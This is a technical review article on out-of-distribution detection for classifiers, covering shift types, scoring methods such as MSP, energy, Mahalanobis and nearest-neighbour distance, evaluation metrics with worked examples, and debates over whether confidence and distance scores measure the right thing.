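# Out-of-distribution detection with label-trained and self-supervised features

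## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing, while a machine-learning model is in use, that an input differs in kind from the model's training data. Inputs from the same source and classes as the training set are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are OOD. Detection is needed because an ordinary classifier divides its confidence among a fixed list of classes and always returns one of them, whatever the input. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and gives each input a score. When the score passes a threshold, the system can withhold the classifier's answer, refer the input to a person, or switch to a safer mode.

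A hospital might train a classifier on microscope images of colon tissue, all from one scanner, with four labels: normal lining, muscle, fat and tumour. The classifier then receives three unfamiliar images. The first shows liver tissue, prepared and scanned in the usual way. The second shows colon muscle, but comes from a different manufacturer's scanner and has paler colours and softer edges. The third is a satellite photograph of farmland, uploaded by mistake. The classifier will give each image one of its four labels. That label may well be right for the muscle image, but none of the four is right for the liver or the farmland.

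### Kinds of shift

The change of scanner is a covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that leaves the correct label the same. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe it as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while the probability of each label given the input, $p(y|x)$, stays constant. The causes they list include blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts, and more rain or fog than the designers anticipated. Liver tissue is a semantic shift, a change in content that puts the correct label outside the training classes. The satellite photograph is both a semantic shift and a large covariate shift.

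Researchers also grade OOD inputs by their distance from the training data. Near-OOD inputs resemble the ID data in content or style, and far-OOD inputs differ in both. No fixed line separates the two, and benchmark designers usually assign whole datasets to one group or the other by judgement. To make the grading measurable, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) computed distances between datasets in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the datasets into near, mid and far groups in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*.

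OOD inputs can also be divided by visual domain. In-domain OOD inputs, also called adjacent OOD, belong to an unseen class but come from the same kind of imagery as the training data, while out-of-domain OOD inputs come from a different kind of imagery. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes a simple way to produce in-domain OOD inputs by randomly choosing some of a dataset's classes as ID and holding out others as OOD. Because both groups come from the same dataset, differences in camera or image format give the detector little help.

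| Input to the colon classifier | Correct label available? | Shift | Distance | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tissue, usual scanner | No | Semantic | Near | In-domain |
| Colon muscle, other scanner | Yes | Covariate | Not graded | Same domain, known class |
| Satellite photograph | No | Semantic and covariate | Far | Out-of-domain |

Real datasets are less tidy than the example. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) includes a close counterpart built from MIDOG, a set of 503 images of tumour tissue in a standard stain. Its classifier sorts 50-by-50-pixel crops into dividing cells, lookalikes of dividing cells, and everything else. Crops that differ mainly in the scanner used count as covariate-shifted ID data. Crops from other cancers, human and canine, are near-OOD, and cells prepared with different stains for different medical purposes are far-OOD. Even the far-OOD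 images are microscope images of cells, so they are much closer to the ID data than a satellite photograph would be.

*DIsoN* (2025) notes that this benchmark's near-OOD group combines new cell types with new staining protocols and new hardware, so a detector could succeed on it by responding to any of these. The group also fits the definition of semantic shift poorly, because the classifier already has a label for a dividing cell, even one in a dog's tumour. Gutbrod and colleagues deliberately allow such cases, placing a dataset in the near-OOD group when its context differs enough that one should expect unreliable classification. In their brain-scan benchmark, a classifier trained on MRI scans receives CT scans of the same subjects. The diagnoses are the same, but the two methods show different features of the tissue.

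Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the muscle image from the second scanner. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) treats images of COVID patients from other sources, such as Hannover Medical School, as data to accept. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an enlarged version of a benchmark suite for natural images, also includes a setting in which an ideal system copes with covariate shift and flags only semantic shift. *DisCoPatch* (2025), however, counts corrupted versions of in-distribution photographs as OOD data that the detector should catch. Gutbrod and colleagues argue for measuring robustness to such shifts separately from the ability to detect them. They point out that medical training data are often scarce, so making a model robust to a new scanner may be harder than warning about the scanner. Either aim can be sensible in a given hospital, but the same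 alarm can count as correct on one benchmark and as a mistake on another, so a detector's result means little unless the reader knows which aim the benchmark adopted.

### From image to decision

A neural classifier reaches its answer in two stages, and a detector can read the output of either. An encoder, which comprises all but the last of the network's layers, turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $h(x)$. A linear head then computes one number per class, the logits:

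$$\ell = W h(x) + b$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $b$ a list of learned offsets. With 512 features and four tissue classes, the head reduces 512 numbers to four. The softmax function finally converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The detector applies a scoring function to the features, logits or probabilities and compares the result with a threshold. To set the threshold, a developer can score ID images held back from training and choose the value that accepts 95% of them. This step requires no OOD data, as Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) stress in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. It fixes the false alarm rate at about 5%, provided that future ID images resemble the held-back ones, but the share of OOD images that the detector will wrongly accept remains unknown.

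### The common scores

Much of the current literature descends from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They began from an awkward fact about softmax probabilities: a classifier of handwritten digits, when they fed it random noise, gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Taken at face value, such a number is a poor measure of confidence. It can still be useful for ranking, however, because genuine digits tend to receive higher probabilities than noise does. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as their score. With the sign reversed, so that a higher value means a more anomalous input, it reads:

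$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c p_c$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on images, text and speech. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, MSP ranked a scene photograph from another dataset as more anomalous than a CIFAR-10 image in 95% of random pairs. The figure was 90% for digits against noise and 85% for digits against characters in printed typefaces. MSP did worse on some text tasks, where the unfamiliar material was more like the training data. It scored 75% when the OOD documents came from five newsgroups left out of training, and 61%, against a chance level of 50%, when a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* received weblog text. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline for others to improve on. Nine years later, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*,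 still counted it among the highly competitive methods.

One weakness of MSP is that softmax discards the overall level of the logits. The logits (8, 2, 1) and (4, −2, −3) differ by 4 in every position, and both give the top class a probability of 0.997. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, retains the level:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}$$

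The full formula has a temperature parameter, set here to 1. The two sets of logits have energies of −8.003 and −4.003, and the higher energy indicates the more anomalous input. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph had a maximum probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a photograph of a house number had a maximum probability of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

Other scores work on the features, before the head has reduced them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class. They also estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features of a class spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that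 spread:

$$D(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 5 units from the class mean along the first feature scores 25/100 = 0.25. An input the same distance away along the second scores 25/1 = 25.

This formula rests on the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud in feature space, and when Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the features of a trained classifier, the assumption failed. Their alternative needs no assumption about shape. They rescale each feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, store the rescaled vectors of the training images, and measure the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest stored vector $z_{(k)}$:

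$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

For CIFAR-10 they chose $k = 50$. Using the fiftieth-nearest neighbour instead of the first prevents a single unusual training image from making an out-of-distribution test image look in-distribution.

The ViM score (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the energy score plus a scaled distance from the feature vector to the subspace in which the training features mostly vary.

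### Computing AUROC and FPR@95 by hand

To evaluate a detector, researchers give it unseen ID and OOD inputs and examine how well its scores separate the two. Suppose detector A gives five colon images the anomaly scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and five liver images the scores 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random OOD input has a higher anomaly score than a random ID input. Five liver images and five colon images make 25 pairs. The liver scores 5, 6, 7 and 8 each exceed four colon scores, and the 10 exceeds all five, which gives 4 × 4 + 5 = 21 correctly ordered pairs. The AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. A tie would count as half a pair. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, either group can be called "positive", since swapping the labels and reversing the sign of every score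 leaves the same pairs correctly ordered.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures the detector at a single threshold and depends heavily on which group counts as positive. One convention treats ID inputs as positive, so the detector must accept at least 95% of them, which here means all five colon images. Detector A can then flag only scores above 9, so it accepts four of the five liver images and FPR@95 is 80%. The other convention treats OOD inputs as positive, so the detector must flag at least 95% of them, which here means all five liver images. Detector A must then flag every score of 5 or more, which includes one of the five colon images, so FPR@95 is 20% for the same ten scores.

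Detector B in the table has the same AUROC and the opposite pattern.

| Detector | Colon (ID) scores | Liver (OOD) scores | AUROC | OOD accepted when 95% of ID pass | ID flagged at 95% of OOD caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 0.84 | 80% | 20% |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.84 | 20% | 80% |

Someone who took A's figure from one paper and B's from another could conclude that the detectors were equally good, or that either one was much better. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature and warned that they produce different metrics that are both called FPR@95. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) reports that studies cite one another while switching between the two conventions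 without explanation.

Both conventions remain in use. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs are accepted, as do Sun and colleagues, the original *OpenOOD* (2022) and, more recently, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, sets it so that 95% of anomalous inputs are caught, and reports the share of clean inputs flagged. Even a stated definition does not always make the convention clear. Gutbrod and colleagues declare OOD inputs the positive class, then define FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Taken literally, that would give every detector 5%, so their figure must be the share of OOD inputs accepted. Some papers report the complement instead. Lee and colleagues give a true negative rate of 54.51% for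 the plain Mahalanobis score on one pair of datasets, which corresponds to an FPR@95 of 45.49% under the ID convention. Under either convention, a lower FPR@95 is better, and an uninformative detector scores about 95%.

The conventions also differ in how closely they match deployment. A developer can find the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs before release, because it doesn't depend on what arrives later. The threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs depends on inputs that nobody has in advance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks that adjust the threshold to each OOD dataset. When they set a single threshold for ODIN, a detector based on softmax probabilities, to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it missed 4.3% of the images in one OOD dataset, 11.4% in a second and 50.9% in a third, a collection of house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was still fairly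 high, at 0.899.

AUROC also does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are. If a laboratory scans 10,000 slides and 100 of them are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of the 9,900 ID slides produces 495 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD slides, about five of every six warnings would be false.

### What a representation keeps

Every score above is computed from what the encoder has retained of the image, and information theory measures how much that is with mutual information. The mutual information between two quantities $X$ and $Z$, written $I(X;Z)$, is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero when the two are independent. It equals $H(X) - H(X|Z)$, where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ before $Z$ is known and $H(X|Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward.

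Imagine an image so simple that two bits describe it. The first bit records the tissue, normal or tumour, and the second the background tint, pale or dark. Each is an independent fair coin toss. The label $Y$ is the tissue bit. A representation $Z$ could retain both bits or only one:

| Representation | Information about the image, $I(X;Z)$ | Information about the label, $I(Y;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue and tint | 2 bits | 1 bit |
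| Tissue only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Tint only | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A representation $Z$ is sufficient for a task if it keeps all the information that the image $X$ carries about the label $Y$, which *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) writes as $I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X)$. Here the image carries one bit about the label, and the tissue alone supplies it, so "tissue and tint" and "tissue only" are both sufficient, and "tint only" is not. The minimal sufficient representation is the one that retains the least information about the image while remaining sufficient. In this case it is "tissue only", which keeps what the training task needs and drops the tint. The same paper proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficient representation is as insensitive as possible to irrelevant variation exactly when it is minimal.

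Ignoring the tint helps a classifier, since the tint should not affect the diagnosis, but it can hurt a detector. If a new scanner produces a tint outside the training range, "tissue only" takes the same value as before, so no score computed from it can change. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) applies this reasoning to classifiers trained on a single domain, but notes that real networks may not compress their inputs fully.

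The minimal representation depends on the training task. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the parallel definition for contrastive learning, which trains without labels, with a second view of the same image replacing the label. If the two views are crops of one slide and share its tint, the tint is part of the information required for the task.

Detectors can be divided into two families by how their features are learned. A label-space detector scores inputs using the logits or features of a classifier trained on the ID class labels. A self-supervised detector uses features from an encoder trained without class labels, on a task derived from the data itself. Both can use the same scoring formula. Nearest-neighbour distance requires only a store of feature vectors and works with any encoder. The Mahalanobis score, as Lee and colleagues define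 it, requires labels to compute the class means, but the encoder may have been trained without them. MSP and energy are computed from logits, so they require a head trained on the ID labels.

The choice of encoder can matter more than the choice of score. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun and colleagues, replacing the Mahalanobis score with nearest-neighbour distance on the same classifier lowered the average false-positive rate at 95% ID acceptance (FPR@95) from 37.94% to 29.15%. Keeping the nearest-neighbour score but training the encoder with supervised contrastive learning, which draws together the features of images that share a label, lowered it further to 11.07%. This was still a label-space detector, and its encoder had trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) rather than 100, which may explain some of the gain. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 20 scores and similarly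 found that which one did best depended more on the learned representation than on the score's design. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest on near-OOD data, whereas with fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the leading scores measured how poorly a low-dimensional subspace reconstructs the features.

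## What confidence and distance scores measure

Most of the scores described so far depend on a classifier trained only on ID data, and Li and colleagues argue that such scores measure the wrong thing. A developer wants to know how likely it is that an input came from a different distribution, but a confidence score such as MSP measures how clearly one of the ID labels fits the input, and a distance score such as Mahalanobis measures how unusual the input's features are. Li and colleagues made this argument in *Position* (2025), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and developed it in an extended version.

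Bayes' rule shows how the quantities differ. The odds that an input $x$ is OOD are

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}|x)}{p(\text{ID}|x)} = \frac{p(x|\text{OOD})}{p(x|\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})}$$

The first ratio on the right compares how likely $x$ is under the OOD source with how likely it is under the ID source. Training on ID data provides no information about the numerator. Anyone who uses confidence or distance as a detector therefore assumes that OOD inputs will tend to produce uncertain predictions or unusual features. This assumption often holds well enough to be useful, as the early results for MSP show. Li and colleagues looked for common situations in which it fails.

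### Confidence in a label

A classifier that separates cars from trucks needs to learn only the features that distinguish them. If a photograph of a dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the classifier will classify it as a truck with high confidence, even though a dog looks little like a truck overall. Li and colleagues reproduced this with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on the automobile and truck classes of CIFAR-10. The network's confidence on dogs overlapped almost entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

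Confidence also fails on ambiguous ID images. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, gives each image one label, but a picture of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a coffee mug, all of which are ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the images with several valid labels. Classifiers were much less certain about these than about other ID images, and confidence separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This comparison uses the ID images on which confidence is likely to be lowest, so it identifies a source of false alarms but does not measure performance on ImageNet as a whole.

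Models make consistently confident predictions on some OOD images. In Textures, a dataset of close-up surface patterns, the "Striped" class produced about the same distribution of confidence as ID photographs, and every confidence score that Li and colleagues tried performed near chance on it. They then tested 14 models on three OOD datasets: ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, MSP wrongly accepted an average of 66.5% of the OOD images. The energy score, the entropy of the softmax probabilities and the maximum logit also averaged above 60%. Individual results varied a good deal. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 83.2% of the images with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and 56.2% with the largest model tested.

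The evidence from language is more mixed. Li and colleagues tested a version of BART, a text model, that its developers had trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Its accuracy on ID pairs was 96.3%. The OOD data were SNLI, which consists of image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. Detectors using confidence scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of the SNLI pairs, about what an uninformative detector would accept. They accepted between 82.6% and 88.4% of the QNLI pairs according to the results table, although the paper's text gives a figure above 92%.

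SNLI is a questionable example because it uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. The shift is therefore covariate, and a confident answer may be correct. QNLI is a different task, so high confidence on it is harder to justify.

### Distance in feature space

Distance scores can flag an input even when the classifier is confident, but they still depend on features that the classifier learned in order to classify. Li and colleagues attribute the errors of distance scores mainly to two causes. Sometimes OOD and ID inputs have nearly indistinguishable features. In other cases the features do differ, but the distance also includes many features that have no bearing on the difference, which Li and colleagues call irrelevant features.

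Li and colleagues measured the first kind of error with an oracle probe. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish features of ID images from those of OOD images, then measured its AUROC on held-out images. A deployed detector could not work this way, since it would need examples of the OOD data in advance. If the probe reaches an AUROC of only 0.90, they count the missing 0.10 as irreducible error, which no score computed from those features could remove. For two convolutional networks and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the probe could not cleanly separate ID images from the harder OOD datasets.

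"Irreducible" is a somewhat stronger word than a linear probe can justify. Li and colleagues describe the probe as a proxy for the best possible detector, but two groups that a flat boundary cannot separate might still be separable with a curved one or a nearest-neighbour score. The probe also uses only the final features, and earlier layers may hold evidence that later layers discard. Its failures are good evidence that a signal is hard to extract from the features, but not proof that the signal is absent.

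A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows how features can become indistinguishable. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes, cats, airplanes and trucks, and then tested it on dogs. Dogs share many of the traits that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, and in a two-dimensional plot their features almost entirely overlapped those of cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The researchers did not report an oracle probe, so some of the error could come from irrelevant features. In a related loss called domain-sensitivity collapse, label training on a single visual domain removes the feature directions that would reveal a different one.

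Irrelevant features make distance scores less accurate because their random variation adds to the distance and obscures the difference between ID and OOD inputs. Suppose that ID features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that an OOD class has the same distribution except that its mean is shifted by 3 on one feature. If the detector uses only that feature, the squared distance from the ID mean averages 1 for ID inputs and 10 for OOD inputs, and the AUROC is about 0.97. If it uses 512 features, the averages are 512 and 521. The difference is still 9, but the squared distances of ID inputs now have a standard deviation of 32, almost all of it due to the other 511 features, and the AUROC falls to about 0.58. With 32 features, it would be about 0.76. The shifted feature is present in all three cases, so an oracle probe with enough data would do well in each.

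Li and colleagues tested how much a detector would improve if it could discard the irrelevant features. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to ID and OOD features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle probe.

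Choosing which directions to keep, and how many, required the OOD data. With features from ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but substantially worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. A developer who tunes a detector on one kind of OOD data may therefore make it worse at detecting other kinds.

Larger models reduce both kinds of error, but both remain in at least one large model trained without class labels. That model, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, is a vision transformer trained on 142 million images, and it was the largest of twelve models that Li and colleagues compared. Even with its features, the oracle probe fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six practical scores did worse than the probe, and much of that gap closed when the researchers used the OOD data to select components.

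### Proposed repairs

Researchers have suggested many ways to make label-space scores more reliable. One is to train an ensemble of several networks and see whether they agree. Bayesian methods do something similar by keeping a range of plausible values $\Theta$ for a network's parameters instead of a single setting. The uncertainty of the combined prediction then splits into two parts, where $H$ is entropy:

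$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y|x,\Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[H(p(y|x,\Theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and epistemic uncertainty measures their disagreement. If two networks both give an image a 50% chance of being a keyboard and a 50% chance of being a mouse, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network instead gives "keyboard" a 99% chance and the other gives "mouse" a 99% chance, the total is still one bit, but about 0.92 bits of it are epistemic. A detector that used only epistemic uncertainty would avoid false alarms on ID images for which the networks all make the same uncertain prediction.

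Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about the label. It goes to zero as the amount of ID data grows, because the range of plausible parameters shrinks, but OOD inputs can still occur. In their experiment, they kept the features of a ResNet-18 fixed and estimated the uncertainty of a final linear layer that sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks. OOD detection got worse as they added training data. This result fits their argument, but it applies most directly to models with fixed features. Separately trained deep networks can agree on every ID input and still disagree on OOD inputs, and more ID data would not necessarily remove that disagreement.

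Outlier exposure addresses the lack of OOD data directly. During training, the developer adds a collection of outlier images and penalizes the network for confident predictions on them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x'),u)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, $u$ assigns equal probability to every class, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty. Training with outliers improved detection on most of the semantic-shift datasets but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are unlike the natural photographs in the outlier set. It also lowered accuracy on ID images. On covariate-shifted images, which showed familiar classes in a different style or with added noise, accuracy dropped by more than 10%.

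A developer could instead train the classifier with one additional class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tried this with two ID classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "unseen" class. The network then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Using more than two example classes would presumably cover more cases, but the examples would still need to represent whatever arrives later, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic in applications such as autonomous driving.

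Hybrid scores combine confidence and distance because each may detect OOD inputs that the other misses. Li and colleagues tested ViM and a simple sum of normalized MSP and Mahalanobis scores. On Textures, hybrids helped with many models. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, the simple sum had no clear advantage over either score alone. No combination can help when an OOD input has the same features as an ID input, because the logits are computed from those features. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the ID data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. It is meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using only ID data. With vision transformers, it did little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis score, while selecting components with OOD data did much better.

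Feature normalization has a stronger record. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, asked why the Mahalanobis score works very well with some ImageNet models and poorly with others that classify equally well. They traced the problem to the norm, or length, of the feature vectors. If each class formed a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$, the squared norms in a class would cluster tightly around

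$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$$

because random variation across about a thousand features largely averages out. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 features, norms varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. Images with short feature vectors scored as ordinary whether they were ID or OOD. This helps explain an odd weakness of the Mahalanobis score, which sometimes fails to flag plain black or single-colour images. Such images tend to activate the network weakly, so their feature vectors are short.

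Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its norm before computing the class means, the covariance and the distance. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score already included this step. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, normalization lowered the average FPR@95, here the share of OOD images accepted, from 42.5% to 34.9%. It helped all but three models.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis | Normalized Mahalanobis |
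|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 43.4% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 84.5% | 46.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 72.0% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 78.7% | 54.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Average of 44 models | 84.4% | 52.7% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

The last three columns give FPR@95, so lower is better. The "augreg" transformer, trained with selected data augmentation and regularization, already had well-behaved norms, and normalization made its detection slightly worse. The clearest gains came on synthetic noise. In 17 such tests, the original score failed 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-pretrained transformer, while the normalized score failed none.

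These results partly counter Li and colleagues' pessimism about distance scores. Normalization removes a substantial part of the error without OOD data or retraining. But it improves only the measure of distance and leaves the encoder unchanged, so an OOD image whose features coincide with those of an ID image will still be classified as ID. On average, the normalized score misclassified about a third of the OOD images.

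The most radical fix is to replace the classifier with a generative model, which estimates the density $p(x|\text{ID})$ of the training data. Li and colleagues point out that this density is only half of the ratio in Bayes' rule. In their one-variable example, ID and OOD values come from normal distributions centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID density flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. The best possible detector flags only high values and reaches about 0.92. A model centred far below 0 would come closest to that ranking, but it would describe the ID data very poorly.

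More realistic generative models behaved similarly. Li and colleagues trained several versions of RealNVP, a density model, on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10 images. Beyond a certain point, versions that assigned higher likelihood to unseen faces were worse at detecting the CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct the Textures images accurately from noise, even though it had never trained on them.

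The one-variable example also shows a limit of Li and colleagues' own recommendation to develop methods that estimate the probability that an input came from another distribution. If the OOD values were centred on −2 instead of 2, the detector that reached 0.92 would reach only 0.08. A method that never sees OOD data must rely on some assumption about where such data will lie, whether or not it uses a classifier. Their criticism of confidence and distance is therefore best understood as a claim that these scores rest on poor assumptions.

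### Whether better classifiers are better detectors

The most direct reply to this criticism comes from *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), which found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes are also better at detecting unseen ones. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting those from new classes, so it concerns semantic shift. The researchers trained networks on some of the classes in several small image datasets, held out the rest, and compared three methods, including MSP. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the held-out ones was 0.95.

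Part of that figure probably reflects differences between the datasets. Handwritten digits are easier to classify and to separate from one another than the objects in TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Vaze and colleagues therefore also compared many architectures trained to recognize the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. They chose unseen classes from the larger ImageNet-21K by their distance from the known classes in its category tree. The correlation was 0.88 for the closest classes and 0.63 for the most distant. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

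They also showed that improving a classifier makes it better at out-of-distribution detection. With longer training, stronger augmentation and other standard techniques, the AUROC of MSP on TinyImageNet rose from a previously reported 0.577 to 0.827. Replacing MSP with the maximum logit raised it to 0.830. This simple approach outperformed the best specialized methods of the time on four of six benchmarks.

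Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the correlation. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Common training losses such as cross-entropy lead to perfect calibration when data are unlimited, so a classifier that generalizes better should usually be better calibrated. They reason that it should then also be less confident about a class it has never seen. This last step does not follow from the definition of calibration, which covers only inputs whose correct label is among the known classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cars and trucks and still be certain that every dog is a truck.

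In later tests, the trend holds among weaker classifiers but has exceptions among strong ones. Li and colleagues tested 54 models and found a nearly linear relation between MSP's AUROC and ImageNet accuracy, up to an accuracy of about 75%. Beyond that, models of similar accuracy differed widely in how well they detected ImageNet-OOD, and pretraining data mattered more. The best results came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, so the supposedly unseen classes may have been in their pretraining data. Vaze and colleagues had noticed the same problem with a vision transformer that outperformed the trend in their comparison.

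Müller and Hein's results show that the relation between accuracy and OOD detection also depends on the score. SwinV2-B is more accurate than the "augreg" transformer, and it detects OOD images slightly better with MSP, much worse with the plain Mahalanobis score, and slightly better with the normalized version. The two ResNet-50 networks depart from the trend even with MSP. Supervised contrastive training lowered accuracy by about two points but reduced the share of OOD images accepted from 72.0% to 54.0%.

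Even where the correlation holds, a good classifier can fail to detect many unseen classes. On the ImageNet part of Vaze and colleagues' benchmark, a ResNet-50 with 78.8% accuracy reached an AUROC of 0.787 on distant classes and 0.728 on close ones. The same method did better on bird species, with 0.883 on distant classes and 0.793 on close ones. For birds, however, they started from a network pretrained without labels on photographs of places, because ordinary ImageNet pretraining would have exposed it to some of the held-out species. Label-trained features may also miss a change of visual domain, however accurate the classifier is, and none of these experiments isolates such a change.

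### Signals that only a supervised reader finds

The gap between an oracle probe and a practical score also appears in text and documents, though it is often small. Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, reports the comparison in a July 2026 preprint, *Decodable but Not Detectable*. The detector studied there switches off random groups of attention heads, the components a transformer uses to relate parts of its input, and records how the features respond as 77 numbers per input. One score fits a Gaussian to the records of ID inputs and flags inputs whose records are far from its centre. The other method, the supervised reader, is an oracle probe that learns from labelled ID and OOD records.

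In the first test, on a collection of scanned documents with memos as the OOD class, the Gaussian score had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, while the supervised reader scored a perfect 1.000. This result came from a mistake in the benchmark. The underlying model had been trained on memos, and the data used to fit the detector also included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. Balachandran removed memos from the training data, retrained the model and repeated the test.

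| Method | AUROC with memos in training | AUROC with memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian score on the 77 numbers | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis on the original features | 0.555 | 0.937 |
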